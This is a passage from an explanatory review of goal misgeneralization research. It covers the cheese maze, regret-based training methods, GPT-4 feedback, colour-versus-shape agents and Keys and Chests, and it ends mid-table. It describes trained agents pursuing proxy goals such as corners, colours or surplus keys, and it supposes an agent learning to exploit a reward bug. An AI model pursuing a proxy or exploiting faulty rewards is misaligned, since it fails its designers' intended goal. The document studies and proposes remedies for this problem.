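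They could also steer the mouse by raising one of the 32,768 numbers at this point in the network, which often sent it towards the matching square in the maze even when the real cheese was elsewhere. This worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network probably also tracks the cheese outside these channels.

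A network can therefore represent where the cheese is even if the agent often passes it by. In CoinRun, Trinh and colleagues found little sign that their agent's features contained the coin's position. This difference could matter for repairing such agents, since it should be easier to change how much weight a network gives to something it already detects than to train it to detect something new. But locating the cheese was useful to this mouse in training because the cheese's position varied within the 5-by-5 region. It was less useful to an agent that always found the cheese in the same corner, and that agent's network may be quite different.

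### When rare evidence is not enough

The region-size experiment varies where the cheese can be, but a designer also needs to know how often the cheese must be away from the cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this question with a formal model in which the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, the situations the agent meets after training. As before, a level counts as distinguishing only if an agent that pursues the proxy goal optimally there can fall short on the true goal by more than C. They call this change in levels a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. The worrying case is an α close to 0 with a β close to 1, because the agent then hardly ever sees the evidence it needs until after training.

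Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the average return over a fixed training distribution. No real training run finds the best policy, so the model allows training to return any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The first theorem shows that such training can go wrong. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that meets all three of these conditions:

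V_intended(π; training) ≥ best possible V_intended in training − ε

V_proxy(π; deployment) = best possible V_proxy in deployment

V_intended(π; deployment) < best possible V_intended in deployment − β × C

This policy performs well enough in training to be accepted, but in deployment it pursues the proxy goal perfectly and does badly on the intended goal.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal optimally in every level, choosing a way to do so that loses more than C in distinguishing levels. By definition, the policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. It can lose at most 1 in distinguishing levels, because returns go no higher than 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance.

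Suppose that α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.8. The proxy policy loses nothing in 99 out of 100 training levels and between 0.8 and 1 in the remaining one. Its average loss in training is at most 0.01, which is below the tolerance of 0.02, so training may return it. In deployment every level is distinguishing, so the same policy loses more than 0.8 per level on average. A loss this large is realistic for the maze. If rewards shrink by 0.1% per step, cheese 20 steps away is worth 0.98, and a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets none of it.

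The theorem shows only that training can return the proxy policy, since policies that always go for the cheese are also within the tolerance. Better optimisation could help by lowering the tolerance. The proxy policy loses more than 0.008 on average in training, so training could not return it if the tolerance were 0.005.

### Minimising the worst-case regret

Since the problem comes from averaging, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for the worst case instead. One can imagine an adversary who sees the policy π and then picks the mix of levels, written Λ, in which the policy's average regret, G(π; Λ), is highest. The minimax expected regret objective is to find the policy for which this highest regret is as low as possible. As before, the theory allows for imperfect optimisation and accepts any policy that comes within ε of the minimum:

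max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ≤ (min over all policies π′ of max over Λ of G(π′; Λ)) + ε

The second theorem states that every such policy does well after the shift:

V_intended(π; deployment) ≥ best possible V_intended in deployment − ε

The policy observes which level it is in, so one policy could in principle behave optimally in all of them and have zero regret. The minimum on the right-hand side is therefore 0, and an accepted policy has a regret of at most ε under any mix of levels, including the deployment distribution.

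With the same numbers as before, an adversary facing the proxy policy would pick only distinguishing levels. The policy's regret would then rise from 0.01 to above 0.8, far outside the tolerance.

| | Average return in training | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the proxy policy under this objective | At most 0.01 | More than 0.8 |
| Tolerance ε | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Can training return the proxy policy? | Yes | No |
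| Possible loss in deployment | More than 0.8 | At most 0.02 |

The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could have picked, so it doesn't apply to kinds of level the designer never included. It also weakens if the agent can't see everything relevant about a level, because then there may be no policy with zero regret on every level. If the adversary finds levels that are only nearly the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far those levels are from the worst.

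Training for the worst return instead of the worst regret fails because the lowest returns come from mazes in which walls cut the cheese off completely, and an agent can learn nothing there. Training for the worst regret doesn't favor these mazes, because the best possible return in them is also 0 and every policy therefore has zero regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an adversary that looks for low returns in the corner maze. For most values of α, about 80% of the mazes it collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the mazes from the non-distinguishing generator, and the agents did badly even with the cheese in its usual place.

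### Ordinary training in two cheese mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three small gridworlds, two of which use cheese. The third, Keys and Chests, has a different kind of proxy, an object that is useful only as a means. Cheese in the Corner is their version of the 2022 maze, on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. The cheese is now usually in the top left corner, but in distinguishing levels it can be anywhere. The mouse earns 1 point if it reaches the cheese within 128 steps.

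In Cheese on a Dish, the cue is an object instead of a place. The cheese and a dish are on the same random square in non-distinguishing levels and on separately chosen squares in distinguishing levels. Only the cheese gives a reward, but touching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first gets no reward.

The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids rather than a picture. Each square in a grid is marked yes or no, with one grid for the walls, one for the mouse's position and one for the cheese. The researchers deliberately supplied six identical grids for the dish, to push the agent towards this proxy and produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization.

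The first experiments used domain randomization, the standard method of training on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Each agent trained for 200 million steps at one value of α, mostly between 0.00001 and 0.1, and then played 256 test levels from the distinguishing generator. In Cheese in the Corner, the agents misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. In CoinRun, by comparison, 2% brought most of the improvement.

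The failing agents kept their skills. They scored well in non-distinguishing levels and reliably reached the corner or the dish in the test levels. Some test levels have no solution, so the fair baseline is the score of the agent trained only on distinguishing levels (α = 1).

These percentages represent many levels. Each round of training used 256 new mazes for 128 steps, so 200 million steps correspond to about 1.6 million mazes. At α = 1%, the mouse in Cheese in the Corner trained on roughly 16,000 mazes from the distinguishing generator and still learned to go to the corner. The CoinRun agent trained with 2% of coins displaced had only about 2,000 levels with a displaced coin, though it could play them repeatedly. The share of the agent's experience that goes against the proxy seems to matter more than the number of levels, because a small share reduces the proxy policy's average reward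 only slightly.

Both thresholds depend on the experimental setup. When the researchers gave the dish a single grid, the same as the cheese, ordinary training became fairly robust even at small values of α. Adding more copies of the dish made the training much more likely to fail. The reward and the mazes were the same in all these runs, so the 1% figure partly reflects how prominent the researchers made the dish. The experiment is useful because it deliberately changes an inductive bias and shows that the agent's goal changes with it.

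Training for longer also helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish at α = 0.1%, agents trained with the ordinary method gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. This agrees with the first theorem, since longer training should reduce the tolerance ε. At lower values of α, longer training helped less, and even after 1.5 billion steps the agents did not perform as well as those trained with most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

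### How PLR and ACCEL multiply rare levels

No one can search every possible maze for the worst ones, so practical methods approximate the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods from unsupervised environment design, in which a program adapts the training levels to the agent's weaknesses.

The researchers used a robust version of prioritized level replay (PLR), which keeps a store of 4,096 levels and trains the agent only on stored levels. In some rounds, PLR draws new levels from the training distribution, has the agent play them without learning, and estimates the agent's regret in each. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in the store and drops the others. In the remaining rounds, the agent trains on levels from the store, and PLR updates their regret estimates.

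A mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there, since it could hardly do better. When the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is close to 1. Even if only one new maze in a thousand is distinguishing, the program keeps that maze in the store and the mouse trains on it repeatedly. As the mouse learns to get the cheese, its regret in these mazes falls and other mazes replace them. Nobody has to identify the corner as a proxy or label the distinguishing mazes, whereas the remedy in CoinRun depended on someone knowing to move the coin.

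ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", also creates new levels. After each round of training, it makes 12 small random changes to the levels the agent has just played, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimates the agent's regret in the edited levels and keeps those with high regret. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese, so an edited copy of a distinguishing maze nearly always remained distinguishing. One rare distinguishing maze can therefore fill the store with variations of itself.

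Both methods depend on estimating regret, which requires knowing the best possible return in a level. The practical estimate uses the highest return that the agent has ever achieved there:

estimated regret = highest return so far in this level − average return of the current policy

For comparison, the researchers also estimated the best possible return. In the two cheese mazes, a program found the shortest path to the cheese and computed the best return from its length. This was possible only because the mazes are simple enough to solve exactly.

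In both cheese environments, the regret-based methods trained on distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution, and they generalized correctly at values of α where ordinary training failed. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them did well at α = 1%, and some also did well at lower values. ACCEL with the ideal estimate was robust at every positive α tested, including 0.001%, where the generator supplies only about 16 distinguishing mazes in all of training.

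The improvement requires more computing time. A run in the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for ordinary training, because the agent also has to play levels that it doesn't learn from.

The second theorem guarantees success for any α, including 0, but the real methods stopped working when distinguishing levels became too rare. The theorem assumes an adversary that can pick any level, whereas PLR can keep only levels the generator produces, and ACCEL with restricted edits can multiply distinguishing levels but not create the first one. In a further test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese as well, and it then prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0. This confirms the explanation, but it also shows that the method depends on someone deciding to let the edits move the cheese.

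They again limited where the cheese could appear in training. The rare distinguishing levels had it only within a certain distance of the usual corner, and the test levels had it anywhere. Ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the region. The regret-based methods also picked out the distinguishing levels, and in some cases that was enough for the mouse to go after cheese in parts of the maze where it had never found any in training.

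The researchers looked for gaps in the agents' performance by placing the cheese in each of the 122 possible positions in one maze. More advanced methods and higher values of α led to success in more positions, but even some successful agents had blind spots where they failed to get the cheese.

The practical regret estimate can be misleading when the agent has never reached the reward in a level. The highest return so far is then 0, so the estimated regret is also 0, even if this is the level where the agent has the most to learn. This rarely matters in a small maze, where a wandering mouse will sometimes find the cheese by chance. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests, where the agent is much less likely to get a high return by chance.

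### If the reward is wrong in the rare levels

The regret-based methods do not require the designer to know the proxy, but the reward must be correct in the distinguishing levels. In a realistic task, unlike in a game, the designer is least likely to have checked the reward in unusual situations.

A wrong reward could do more harm under these methods than under ordinary training. Suppose a bug pays the mouse 5 points for bumping into a certain wall in one maze out of 10,000. The bug would have little effect on ordinary training, since it adds at most 0.0005 points to the average. But once some run has stumbled on the bug, a mouse that goes for the cheese and earns 1 point seems to have a regret of 4 in that maze. PLR would keep the maze and ACCEL would copy it, and the mouse would train on the bug until it had learned to exploit it. Levels where the agent has the wrong goal and levels where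 the reward is wrong both produce high regret, so a search for the first kind can't distinguish them from the second.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave this problem to future work. They propose methods that treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty. If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, they suggest other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert for help.

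### Feedback from a language model

Another option is to get the missing judgement about unusual levels from a source other than the game's reward. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo. They used the Procgen maze with the cheese in a top right region of size 1 to 10, and assumed that the designer could neither change the training mazes nor read the game's reward in new ones.

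The mouse first trained in the usual way for two thirds of its 75 million steps. The researchers then gave GPT-4 a written description of the task and of 300 of the mouse's runs, and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the training couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. It also listed other possible problems, which the researchers did not pursue.

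Following its suggestion, they created mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and recorded 158 of the mouse's runs in them. They combined these runs into 1,800 pairs and asked GPT-4 which run in each pair was better. They asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, because GPT-4 slightly tended to choose whichever run came second. They used the answers to train a reward model, a network that assigns a learned reward to each step of a run. They trained it to reproduce GPT-4's choices using the formula that Brown and Young used for pairs of objects, with a run's total learned reward as its score.

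For the last third of its training the mouse went back to the original mazes, but with a mixture of the two rewards:

reward = λ × learned reward + (1 − λ) × game reward

In the main version λ was 1, so the learned reward replaced the game's reward entirely. For comparison, a second mouse trained on the game's reward throughout.

Agents trained with either reward scored the maximum in training. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse trained with the learned reward scored higher than the one trained with the game's reward for seven of the ten region sizes (2 to 7, and 9) and about the same for the other three. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, as expected, because every training level is non-distinguishing at that size and better feedback has nothing to correct. For small regions, an equal mixture of the two rewards (λ = 0.5) did no better than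 the game's reward alone.

Nait El Barj and Sautory say their method avoids training the agent on the new kind of maze. That is true, but the agent's reward was learned from runs in mazes with the cheese anywhere, so the agent got information about those mazes indirectly. The method therefore still needs access to distinguishing levels, where it uses a language model's evaluations in place of the correct reward.

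They also suggest that their agents tended to learn a location because a position may be simpler to learn than an object's appearance, or because the cheese may not stand out enough for the network to detect it. Mini and colleagues found 11 cheese-tracking channels, which is evidence against the second explanation, at least for a region of size 5, but their agent had trained for more than twice as long.

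The researchers tested GPT-4's judgement on 100 mazes, each with a path drawn through it. Half of the paths led to the cheese, and GPT-4 correctly judged whether the path reached it in 77% of the mazes, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked to solve 50 mazes itself, it succeeded in only 10%, all of which needed three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this gap as promising because it suggests that a language model can supervise a task it can't perform. However, the maze makes supervision unusually easy, since a few lines of code could check without error whether a path ends at the cheese. The method would be more valuable in tasks without such a check, but there it would also be harder to find out how often the language model's judgement is wrong.

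## Colour against shape: the yellow line

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the cue is separate from the goal, so a designer can move the coin or the cheese and leave the wall or the corner in place. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which the two competing features belong to the same object. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each Procgen maze, so the line's position couldn't serve as a cue. Instead of the yellow line, each test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also placed at random, so one object had the familiar colour and the other the familiar shape.

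The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 test runs, not counting those in which the red line lay on the only path to the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. An earlier version of the experiment, from 2021, used a yellow gem in training and then offered a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. The agent again followed the colour and went to the yellow star.

Langosco and colleagues call this "observation ambiguity". When the coin moves in CoinRun, the reward function still determines the right answer, because it rewards touching the coin wherever it is. In the maze, the training reward is for reaching a yellow line, and neither test object is a yellow line. "Go to yellow things", "go to lines" and "go to yellow lines" all earn the maximum reward in training, so the reward gives no basis for choosing among them.

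Language learners face the same problem. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) retells an example by the philosopher W.V.O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a native speaker call out "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean rabbits, animals, white things or that particular rabbit. Children narrow down the options with built-in biases, such as a tendency to extend a new word to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour. The maze agent seemed to have the opposite bias, favouring colour over shape.

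### What the agent could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce the result with the original code and found an unplanned confound. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels for human viewers, but shrinks the image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, each square is then only two or three pixels wide, and a thin object can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was completely invisible to the agent about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

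In about half of the test levels, then, the agent had no red line to choose. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the original result is relatively weak. A rough calculation shows how much the invisible lines could matter. Suppose an agent has no preference, goes to whichever object it can see, and takes each equally often when it sees both or neither. Its share of gems would be:

½ + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.65

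Visibility alone could therefore produce a preference of about 65% for the gem. The reported 89% is well above that, so the agent probably did favour the gem, but with a preference weaker than 89%.

The shrinking also affects how to interpret the preference. When the objects were visible, they were one to four coloured pixels, too small to have much shape, so the agent may have relied on colour because the image showed little else about the goal. The training line must often have been invisible too, so the agent may have learned to search without seeing the goal, for example by following the left-hand wall, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest.

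### A smaller maze and a hundred agents

They then redesigned the maze to remove these differences. Every new maze is 5 by 5 squares and fills the whole image, so the agent can make out the shapes. They redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours, so that a yellow line and a yellow gem are exactly the same yellow. They also removed dead ends, so that neither object can block the only way to the other. Touching either object ends a test run, and each gives a different reward, so the program can record which one the agent chose.

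Training was also much faster in the smaller maze, taking about 40 minutes per run on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. In total, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

The main experiment used 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line. Their training differed only in the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, which here determined the network's starting values and the training levels. Every agent then played the same 1,000 test levels.

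They measured skill by average episode length. A trained agent reaches an object in about 4 steps, while an agent moving at random takes about 96. The average can mislead, because an agent that plays perfectly in most levels and gets stuck in the rest would look worse than a random one. They report that this rarely happened.

The preference score is how often an agent reaches one object before the other. The maze is so small that an agent often steps on the wrong object on its way to the right one. When the maze held a yellow line and an invisible object, an agent stepped on the invisible one first about 20% of the time. A score of 80%, not 100%, therefore counts as full preference. A score near 20% means full preference for the other object, and 50% means no preference.

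The first agent trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in 2022. Most of the 100 agents did too, usually strongly and without losing skill. The original finding therefore holds even when the agent can see both objects, but several equally skilled agents had no preference.

### One colour channel

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents now chose the line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. If the agents were following colour, a green line should have attracted them no more than a red one. With a blue line, the agents went back to choosing the gem, although some lost part of their skill.

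This happens because the agent receives its image as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue. On a black background, a yellow line appears as a bright line in both the red and green channels, and the agent needs only one of them to find it. Training doesn't favour either channel, so which one the agent uses is arbitrary.

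A red line appears only in the red channel and a green line only in the green. If an agent relies on a single channel and prefers the familiar shape when two objects are equally bright in that channel, it should choose as follows.

| Choice offered | Agent relying on the green channel | Agent relying on the red channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem or red line | Gem, since the red line is invisible | Red line, which looks like the training goal |
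| Yellow gem or green line | Green line, which looks like the training goal | Gem, since the green line is invisible |
| Red line or green line | Green line | Red line |

An agent that relies on the green channel appears to choose by colour when the line is red and by shape when the line is green, though it uses the same rule both times.

If the choice of channel is arbitrary, about as many agents should have chosen the red line over the gem as chose the green line over it, but few chose the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the mazes' decorative backgrounds were the cause, because their colours are unevenly spread over the three channels and can make an object stand out more in one than in another. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the red-line and green-line results became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green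 line, roughly equal numbers preferred each. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. Agents that preferred the red line lost some skill in this test, unlike those that preferred the green line, possibly because of the colours of the walls or the mouse.

The table also implies that agents that prefer the green line to the red line should prefer the yellow gem to the red line. To check this, the researchers ran a regression across the 100 agents, using each agent's preference between the two lines to predict its preference between the gem and the red line. The R² was 0.56, meaning that the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The researchers call the relationship reasonably strong but less robust than they expected.

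Shape probably accounts for some of the remaining 44%. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that responded only to that brightness would not prefer one to the other. The agents that strongly preferred the green line must have responded to something else as well, most likely its familiar shape. Agent-8894, named after its seed, is a clear example from the regression. It preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned about both colour and shape and gave shape more weight.

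Another experiment contradicts the simplest form of the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Because a red line appears in only one colour channel, they expected no ambiguity about channels and no goal misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem. The researchers say they can't explain this.

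Another of their results may help explain this. When the same kind of agent had to choose between a red line and a blue or green one, it took the red line more than 80% of the time. Even a complete preference for red would not produce a rate that high, so these agents must have been steering around the other line, perhaps because they treated it as a wall. If they avoided green, a yellow line, which is half green, would attract them less than a purely red gem. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, an agent can learn what to avoid from a colour channel in which its goal never appears.

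### Outliers among 512 agents

Because some agents in these tests behaved unlike all the others, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 more agents to look for rare behaviour. The goal was now a white line on black, which appears in all three colour channels, so agents can detect it in more ways. Each agent played 1,000 levels of 11 different two-object tests.

Most outliers had odd colour preferences. Two agents didn't prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue, but strongly favoured purple ones. Agent-439 was the only highly skilled agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

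Anyone who searches 512 agents and 11 tests for oddities will find some, and the researchers dismiss one of theirs, an agent with circular preferences, as almost certainly a statistical accident. But with 1,000 levels per test, chance would move a score by only a point or two, so the agents with strong preferences really did behave unusually, even though only the random seed differed in their training.

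Image classifiers had shown similar variation years earlier. Ritter and colleagues tested whether trained networks matched a picture of an object to one with the same shape or one with the same colour. One network chose the shape match 68% of the time on a standard set of psychologists' pictures and 97% on pictures from the web. The strength of this shape bias varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed, and even during a single training run, although the networks all classified ordinary images almost equally well.

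The same happens with rules more abstract than colour and shape. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained models to classify strings of brackets, using examples that could be classified perfectly either by counting the brackets or by checking how they nest. On strings where the two rules gave different answers, independently trained models clustered around one rule or the other, and the random seed was one factor in which rule it was.

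Larger models may vary less between seeds in some respects. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of language models trained with different seeds. The predictions first became more alike and then diverged. Later in training, those of larger models converged again, but those of smaller models never did. However, average agreement between models is little evidence of how they will handle ambiguous cases, since the maze agents also agreed almost perfectly on the task they had trained for.

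### How many training runs a claim needs

The 102 runs behind the 89% figure and the 1,000 levels in the later study measure how consistently a trained agent behaves, but they can't show what another agent with the same training would do. Langosco and colleagues write that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across multiple seeds, but they don't report the preference for each seed separately.

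One training run is enough to show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but many more are needed to claim that it usually does. If one agent in five would learn a different goal, five runs would still produce no such agent about a third of the time, and it would take 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For behaviour as rare as Agent-439's, the same chance would take about 1,500 runs.

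According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), comparisons across several seeds are rare for large language models because even adapting an existing model is expensive. That study used three seeds, and if one training run in five behaved differently, a sample of three would include no such run about half the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider experiments like theirs infeasible on the most advanced models, and warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold if the developer retrained the model.

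A few repeats still help, because they show how large a difference has to be to be meaningful. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes seed reruns as a control condition rather than an extra experiment. The researchers had been comparing training recipes on the assumption that the same recipe would score the same twice. When they repeated one recipe and changed only the seed, scores varied between runs by about twice the sampling error usually reported for such comparisons.

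In their maze study, Brown and Young trained many agents on different goals, with a single seed for each. They argue that the many combinations of colours and shapes serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This works better for averages over many agents than for any single comparison.

Their agents leaned towards shape overall, the reverse of the 2022 result, but the preference depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. In a model fitted to all their agents, the feature strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls. Agents therefore have no general preference between colour and shape, even within one kind of maze.

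Brown and Young's agents also saw the maze in much more detail, with each square 16 by 16 pixels, compared with two or three pixels across in the largest mazes of the 2022 study. A designer can check for lost detail by inspecting the exact image the network receives, one channel at a time, and counting how many pixels of each object remain. Videos made for human viewers won't reveal the loss, because they show the game at full resolution. Testing agents in mazes with no visible objects also helps. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still finished such mazes in 38 steps on average instead of 96, so they had some skill at searching that didn't depend on seeing the goal.

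### Whether the agent's goal was wrong

Langosco and colleagues call their result goal misgeneralization "if" the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems", and Ramanauskas and Şimşek add the same condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by reference to the designer's intended goal, but in this experiment the designer never had to state one. If the designer wanted yellow things, the agent that took the gem did as intended. The definition also requires low reward at test, which can't be judged until somebody decides which object should earn reward.

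As with CoinRun, such cases are worth studying because real tasks could be ambiguous too. A designer might care only about lines but happen to have only yellow ones for training. That possibility doesn't make the gem the wrong choice in the 2022 test, so Brown and Young's broader term "goal generalisation" describes the test more accurately.

The colour-channel results better justify the term "misgeneralization". An agent that relies on the green channel chooses the yellow gem over the red line, which is wrong if the designer wanted lines, and the green line over the yellow gem, which is wrong if the designer wanted yellow things. Most of the 100 agents trained on decorated backgrounds made the first choice and many made the second, so a good number probably made both. An agent that makes both choices has the wrong goal under either intention, but both tests are needed to show this.

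A designer who has a goal in mind can write it into the environment. If the goal is lines, the scoring code should reward red lines and not yellow gems, in the test levels and in at least a small share of the training levels. Mazes with those objects then become distinguishing levels.

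## Keys and shields: means mistaken for the goal

The end wall in CoinRun and the corner in the cheese maze predict reward during training, but the agent never needs them. Other features predict reward because the agent needs them, at least for a while. Keys and Chests tests what an agent does when something useful throughout training becomes mostly useless.

The game is a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by moving onto it. Moving onto a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Training mazes have few keys and many chests, while test mazes have many keys and few chests. Langosco and colleagues built the first version for their 2022 paper and credit Matthew Barnett with suggesting the environment in 2019.

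### Which keys are worth collecting

Each chest takes one key, so the number of chests an agent can open depends on whichever object is scarcer:

chests opened ≤ min(keys, chests)

Two kinds of level from a later version of the game show what this means for the keys.

| | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Most chests the agent can open | 3 | 3 |
| Keys it can use | 3 | 3 |
| Keys it can't use | 0 | 7 |
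| Chests that stay closed | 7 | 0 |

With 3 keys and 10 chests, the agent can use every key to open a chest, so collecting all the keys it can find wastes no effort. It hardly has to look for chests, because it will probably pass one on the way to the next key. With 10 keys and 3 chests, only three keys are worth collecting, the ones that let the agent open the chests soonest. A fourth key does no harm if it lies on the way to a chest, but a detour to fetch it delays the reward.

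A delay by itself reduces an agent's return only slightly. If each chest is worth 1 point and rewards shrink by 0.1% per step, an agent that opens its three chests at steps 10, 20 and 30 gets a return of 2.94. If it first spends 60 steps collecting spare keys, it gets 2.77. Even if it opens its last chest just before a time limit of 128 steps, the delay reduces its return by at most about 12%. It loses far more if time runs out while chests are still closed.

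The agent needs a key to open a chest, so a key isn't just a cue, as a wall is. The misleading feature is the number of keys collected, which matches the number of chests opened only while keys are scarce. The confounder is the generator's setting for how many of each object to place. This kind of proxy is also harder to train away, because the agent can't learn to ignore keys the way a mouse can learn to ignore the corner of a maze. It has to learn when it has enough of them.

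### What collecting too many keys would prove

Barnett wanted to produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective that may differ from the reward. He expected the agent to learn the simple objective of collecting as many keys as possible and to keep pursuing it when keys became plentiful. He compared this to people's craving for calories, which were scarce when humans evolved and are now abundant. To show that the agent was still competent, he proposed testing it in mazes much larger than those it had trained in.

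Readers of the proposal questioned how much such a result would show. One pointed out that an agent with a very simple policy might collect keys without any internal search. Another asked why the search mattered, since the danger comes from agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong objective, however they choose their moves. Barnett agreed with the first point and suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one optimal at collecting keys and the other at opening chests. If the agent behaved more like the key-collecting program, it had probably learned the wrong objective.

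That comparison would help identify the agent's goal, but it can't show whether the agent searches, because a search and a set of well-trained reactions can produce the same path through a maze. Langosco and colleagues write that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it.

In the version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built in 2025, the agent learns to collect too many keys even though it sees the whole maze. Another reader had reasonably predicted that the experiment was more likely to work if the agent could see only a small area around itself, because an agent that saw the whole maze could easily learn to fetch the nearest key and then go to the nearest chest, a rule that works just as well when keys are plentiful.

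### The 2022 experiment

Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist, another game from the Procgen suite. Their training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and their test levels had twice as many keys as chests. At test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these keys instead of opening the remaining chests. This suggests that things that look like keys attracted it even when they were no use. The agent also misread the screen, since a competent key collector would know that it already had those keys. The display may have confused the agent because it seldom held several keys at once in training, when there was nearly always a chest nearby.

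The agent earned much less reward in the test levels than in training. Langosco and colleagues describe the over-collection but don't say how often it happened, so this result is harder to assess than their CoinRun experiments, where they measured the frequency of each kind of failure.

### The 2025 version

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game as a 13-by-13 gridworld, using the numbers in the table above. The agent is again a mouse, and it earns 1 point per chest. An episode ends when the mouse has opened as many chests as the level allows, or after 128 steps. The keys it carries appear in a separate grid of its observation, which should make them harder to confuse with keys lying in the maze.

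The levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are only approximately non-distinguishing. The researchers describe a possible proxy goal that rewards collecting keys as well as opening chests. A mouse pursuing it in these levels would fetch some keys earlier than it should, but would still open chests. If this delayed each chest by 15 steps, the mouse would lose about 1.5% of its return, whereas a corner-seeking mouse loses nothing when the cheese is in the corner.

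The researchers trained each mouse for 400 million steps, twice as long as in the cheese mazes. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the mice misgeneralized unless at least about 10% of the levels had plentiful keys, roughly the same threshold as in Cheese in the Corner. When 1% of the levels had plentiful keys, a mouse encountered about 31,000 such levels and still misgeneralized.

Some of this failure could come from a lack of skill. A mouse surrounded by chests gets little practice at crossing a maze to find one, which it needs to do when there are only three. In one baseline, mice trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did not score well on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, where there are no spare keys to collect. Changing the number of objects can therefore lower a mouse's score even when the key proxy can't be responsible.

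Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked for the proxy by measuring how many keys the mouse held on average. Since these test levels have only three chests, a mouse holding more than three keys has probably put too much weight on collecting them. Mice with lower scores tended to hold more keys. This supports the proxy explanation, but a mouse that wandered without finding any chests would also accumulate keys. Comparing these mice with one that moves at random would help separate the two explanations.

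### How a regret estimate goes wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret, one of the methods from the cheese mazes, did worse than ordinary training. This estimate uses the mouse's highest return so far in a level as the best possible return.

With 3 keys and 10 chests, the estimate is reasonable because chests are so common that a mouse will often do well by luck. With only 3 chests, the mouse is much less likely to open all of them by chance, and the estimate then equates its poor record with the best possible performance.

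| | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
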